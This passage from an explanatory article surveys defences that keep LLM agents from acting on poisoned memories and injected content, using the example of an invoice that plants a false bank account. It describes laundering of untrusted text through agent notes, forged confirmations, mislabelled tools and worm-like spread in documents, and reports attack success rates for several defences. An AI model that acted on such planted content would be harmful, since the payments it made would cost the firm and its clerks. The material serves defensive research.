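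The gate uses no language model. If the tool call cites particular memories, the gate checks those. Otherwise it looks for memories that mention the same account, address or file as the call. When several match, the gate goes by the least trusted one, and when the match is unclear, it considers every memory the agent has retrieved.

### The remembered bank account

If the agent reads the furniture supplier's invoice in January and writes a note for later, the firewall would treat the claims in that note separately.

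| Claim in the note | Sources | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices go in the supplier's folder | Clerk's request | User history |
| The supplier's account ends in 4417 | PDF | External |
| The clerk pays this supplier into the account ending in 4417 | Clerk's request, PDF | min(User history, External) = External |

The third claim is laundered, but the record still shows that the account number came from the PDF.

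In February the clerk asks the agent to pay the bill. The agent retrieves the note and proposes a transfer to the account ending in 4417. The gate matches the account to the note, finds that only external content supports it, and refuses the payment or asks for confirmation. The clerk can ring the supplier on a number the firm already had. If the account is right, the clerk confirms it, and the platform records the confirmation for that account, perhaps with a limit on the amount. The agent can use the confirmation again in March, unless March's invoice names a different account.

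The clerk can still ask the agent which account the invoice gave, because reading requires only external authority. The firewall limits the actions a note can cause but doesn't hide its contents, so a false figure in the note could still mislead the clerk.

This policy is stricter than the one in the previous section, which let the agent pay an account on the approved supplier list. Here, an account that the agent remembers from the list is only at the "trusted tool" level and also needs confirmation. One approval per supplier seems like little extra work. However, Xu and colleagues don't cover attackers who persuade the clerk to confirm a false account. A clerk who approves it without phoning the supplier gives it the highest level a user can grant.

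### What the results depend on

No unauthorised high-risk action passed the complete firewall in any test with intact records. The tests included 629 malicious cases adapted from AgentDojo runs and 1,824 malicious web pages. Zero successes in 629 cases puts the true success rate for cases of the same kind below about 0.5 per cent. In the main tests, the firewall also let through every legitimate action.

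These figures follow almost directly from the test design, because every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation, no attack did, and the gate checks for that confirmation. The tests do show that the record survived summarising, storage and retrieval, and that the software applied the rule correctly. They don't measure how often a real clerk would have to confirm an action, or how carefully the clerk would check it first.

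Xu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On one set of invented cases, with Qwen2.5-3B writing the memories, attacks succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time without a defence and 96.7 per cent of the time when the memories mentioned their sources in words but no gate checked the actions, so mentioning the sources alone didn't help. Without source records, the gate blocked every attack and every legitimate action. A filter that looked for signs of the source in ordinary summaries had no effect, because summarising had already removed those signs.

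One reduced version had no gate but filtered memories whose text had been written to preserve the source. It did as well as the full system, but it relies on generated text, which an attacker may be able to imitate. When the researchers asked a model to infer the source from a memory's wording, a strict version of this check blocked all legitimate actions and a lenient one let through 98.4 per cent of attacks.

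The firewall's guarantee depends on intact provenance and confirmation records and on risk labels that nobody can alter. The researchers tested the firewall with some of these missing or wrong.

| Fault | Attacks that passed | Legitimate actions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
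| 10% of sources changed to "user history" | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to "reading" | 11.2% | 100% |

False provenance records let attacks through at roughly the rate at which someone falsifies them. Missing records make the agent less useful. Relabelling a source as "user history" did no harm because a payment requires more than that label. The most dangerous mistake may be an ordinary one, such as a developer labelling a new payment tool as read-only.

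### Signed notes and second sources

A firm could also sign its agent's notes. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the file has changed. Signing protects a memory store against someone who inserts or alters notes directly.

Signing notes doesn't protect against laundering. Ouyang and Hou tested signed notes against three kinds of memory attack, and two succeeded. In the hardest case, the signature was genuine because the agent itself had read the attacker's material, summarised it and signed the result.

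Their own system also records which earlier entries influenced each new one and estimates the strength of each link. A note inherits the untrusted label if every link back to an outside source exceeds a threshold. The system stopped all three attacks, but the test used fixed attack texts and no live model. Its main weakness is that the estimates can fall as an agent rewrites its notes. If the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30 per cent weaker than the one before, the fifth has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the first rewritten note would inherit the label, but the fifth would not.

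A record of the links between notes could also help an administrator find and remove the original planted text along with later notes that repeat it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, planted text multiplied as the memory system recorded the agent's own actions.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, avoids estimates by fixing a note's authority when the agent writes it, from the channels its sources came through. A payment to an account from untrusted memory then needs one of two things:

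- support from two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank;
- a single-use authorisation from the user for that payee and that amount.

Two copies of the same invoice do not count as corroboration. The single-use authorisation is also stricter than the yes-or-no confirmation that Xu and colleagues tested, because changing the amount cancels the authorisation. Louck reports that laundering succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against earlier kinds of defence and never against this one. Louck also built the benchmark and implemented the rival defences, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

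Checking a second source can expose a false account number, which a provenance record can't do by itself. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that agents should check claims against other evidence because attackers can mislead them without planting any instruction.

### Tracing an action after the event

If the firm has already paid the wrong account, it will want to know which file caused the payment. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is meant to work this out from an agent's logs. It only audits what the agent has already done, so it might trace February's payment to January's PDF, but it couldn't have stopped the payment.

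NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph in which each node is a tool call, with its inputs, labels and session. Each edge records, with a confidence score, that external content passed from one call to another. When the agent saves something, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves it. NeuroTaint then checks every action with consequences for three kinds of flow.

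**Explicit content propagation** means that the outside content appears in the action, possibly reworded. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to incoming content and checks whether the code appears in the action. It also compares the wording and meaning of the content and the action, as a whole and in parts.

**Implicit control influence** means that the content changes what the agent does without appearing in the action. For example, a false policy might cause the agent to forward a customer's e-mail, even though the e-mail never mentions the policy. NeuroTaint replaces the suspected source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

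**Asynchronous provenance reuse** means that the content reaches the action through stored memory or a later session. The laundered bank account is an example.

Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint achieved an F1 of 0.928 on them, with 13 missed flows and 16 false alarms. FIDES, which they used for comparison, scored 0.522, with 92 missed flows and 106 false alarms.

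The difference is weak evidence of which system protects an agent better. A program that flagged every scenario would have scored 0.667, well above FIDES. FIDES treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as reason to intervene, even if the source's content never reached the action. That caution is reasonable in a system that blocks actions, but this benchmark counts it as a false alarm. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be due to how the researchers connected it.

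The scenarios also match the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. On two older benchmarks by other researchers, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the systems scored almost the same, with 0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 each on ToolEmu. NeuroTaint's lowest detection rate on its own benchmark was with the memory program Mem0, where it found 7 of 10 flows.

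An audit of this kind needs complete, unaltered logs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends recording the user, time, session, original request, tool and tool inputs for each action. It also suggests that each entry include a code computed from the previous entry, so that later changes can be detected. Few developers seem to do this. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues found few reports of such protection, and none of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested a complete provenance chain.

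### Signatures and credentials on files

The supplier can sign the invoice too. A certificate from a recognised authority links the supplier's key to its name, so the firm can check that the supplier issued this exact file. A forged invoice that only copied the supplier's logo would fail that check.

A valid signature doesn't make a file's text safe for an agent to obey. It covers everything in the file, including any white text, and stays valid whatever instructions the file contains. An attacker may have broken into the supplier's computer, or the supplier may have pasted a stranger's words into the invoice without reading them. A fraudster can also validly sign a file under the name of a company that sounds like the supplier. In the firewall's terms, a valid signature makes the source field more reliable but leaves the trust level at "external".

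The same applies to content credentials, a newer standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A credential is a signed record of how someone made and edited a file. According to C2PA (2025), a credential uses the same type of certificate as a PDF signature and becomes invalid if the file changes. C2PA also states that a credential does not show whether the information in it is true. An independent analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), concludes that credentials provide "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

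Unlike ordinary signatures, credentials can list a file's "ingredients", the earlier files and other inputs that went into it. If Copilot had listed the infected market analysis as an ingredient of the financial report, and each later report had listed its own sources, a firm could have traced the Word worm back to the first file. Måløy suggested something similar.

The main limitation is that credentials are voluntary and easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. C2PA's *Content Credentials* also encourages developers to let creators withhold some provenance data. A missing credential therefore doesn't show whether a file is trustworthy. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes using credentials to reject unauthenticated inputs before they reach an agent. In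 an accounts department, this would block every honest supplier that doesn't use credentials, while still letting through planted instructions in files that have them.

### What conversion removes

Even a file with a valid signature or credential loses it at text extraction. The signature covers the bytes of the PDF, so it can't be used to verify the extracted text, which consists of different bytes. Plain text also has nowhere to put a credential, and C2PA's guidance suggests storing credentials for such formats in a separate repository. The program that opens the invoice therefore has to check the signature first, then write the result into a record that stays attached to the text.

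Windows attaches a simpler mark to files from the internet, and Office opens these files in a restricted, read-only mode. Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* explains that this reduces the danger from viruses and other malware. Read-only mode does not protect against a planted instruction, because a person or a program can still read the text.

The Windows mark also records where a copy came from, not who wrote it. Windows stores the mark in the file system, separately from the file's contents, so it is lost when someone copies the file to a USB drive in a format that can't hold it, or uploads the contents to a chat service. An agent on the clerk's computer could label a file external because it has the mark, but a missing mark wouldn't be a reason to trust the file.

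### Origin by field in logs

A log needs finer labels than a PDF, because a single entry mixes trusted and untrusted text. When the supplier's invoice arrives, the mail server's log entry might contain these fields:

| Field | Who determines it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Time of arrival | Mail server | Trusted |
| Delivery result | Mail server | Trusted |
| Sender's name | Sender | External |
| Subject line | Sender | External |

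An agent could then retry a delivery because the result field records a failure, but it couldn't run a command found in the subject line. Pandey and Bhujang conclude from their experiments that the most important defences separate the origin of each field from the instruction channel before anything reaches the model. Unlike Pasquini and colleagues' neutral labels, this approach can keep the outsider's words for investigators.

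Provenance labels depend on the boundaries between fields, but many programs join the fields into one line of text. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool that works on such raw lines. Sieve gives a model a sample of the log, and the model writes a program to search the rest. For logs that outsiders can partly write, the paper suggests removing suspected attacker-controlled text from the sample, but without reliable fields the software has to guess which text that is.

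Chaining log entries doesn't solve this problem either. Like a signature on an invoice, the chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the server wrote it, but it also preserves any instruction planted in the original entry.

### Agents that receive the marks

Some systems already tell an agent where text came from. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a study of AI security in healthcare, describes agents whose surrounding software wraps each incoming message in an envelope with the sender's identity, the channel and the time. The model is instructed to trust only the envelope for these details. The software also marks forwarded messages and tool results as untrusted. The envelope makes it harder to impersonate a colleague by changing a display name, but the model still has to follow the marks, and the paper acknowledges that they reduce injection without eliminating it. Microsoft's *Considerations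 for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes a similar mark on web content in the Edge browser's agent.

Both systems mark text by how it arrived. Neither account describes passing on a signature, a content credential or the Windows download mark.

A wider scheme would need a common format, because an agent may get its mail, files and supplier list from different companies. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its existing marks describe tools, for example whether a tool only reads data or can reach the outside world. In March 2026, according to the project's own account (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a draft by GitHub and OpenAI staff proposed marks for trust and sensitivity. Developers were still discussing whether marks should also apply to the results a tool returns, which would include the invoice.

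With such marks, the agent's software could treat a session as tainted once the agent had read outside content, and require approval for later actions. But the standard treats every mark as a hint, since a dishonest service can describe itself as harmless. Its maintainers advise developers to rely on other controls for firm guarantees. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes one possible control, SAMOS, a gateway that intercepts every MCP tool call and uses the annotations to enforce information-flow policies. The gateway can refuse any call the model makes, but it depends on the annotations being accurate.

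To track the source of the clerk's account number, the mail service would have to mark the invoice as external, the extraction program would have to keep that mark, and the memory system would have to store it with the note. If any of them dropped the mark, a firewall like Xu and colleagues' would treat the source as unknown in February and ask the clerk, but most memory systems would treat the note as ordinary and the agent could pay.
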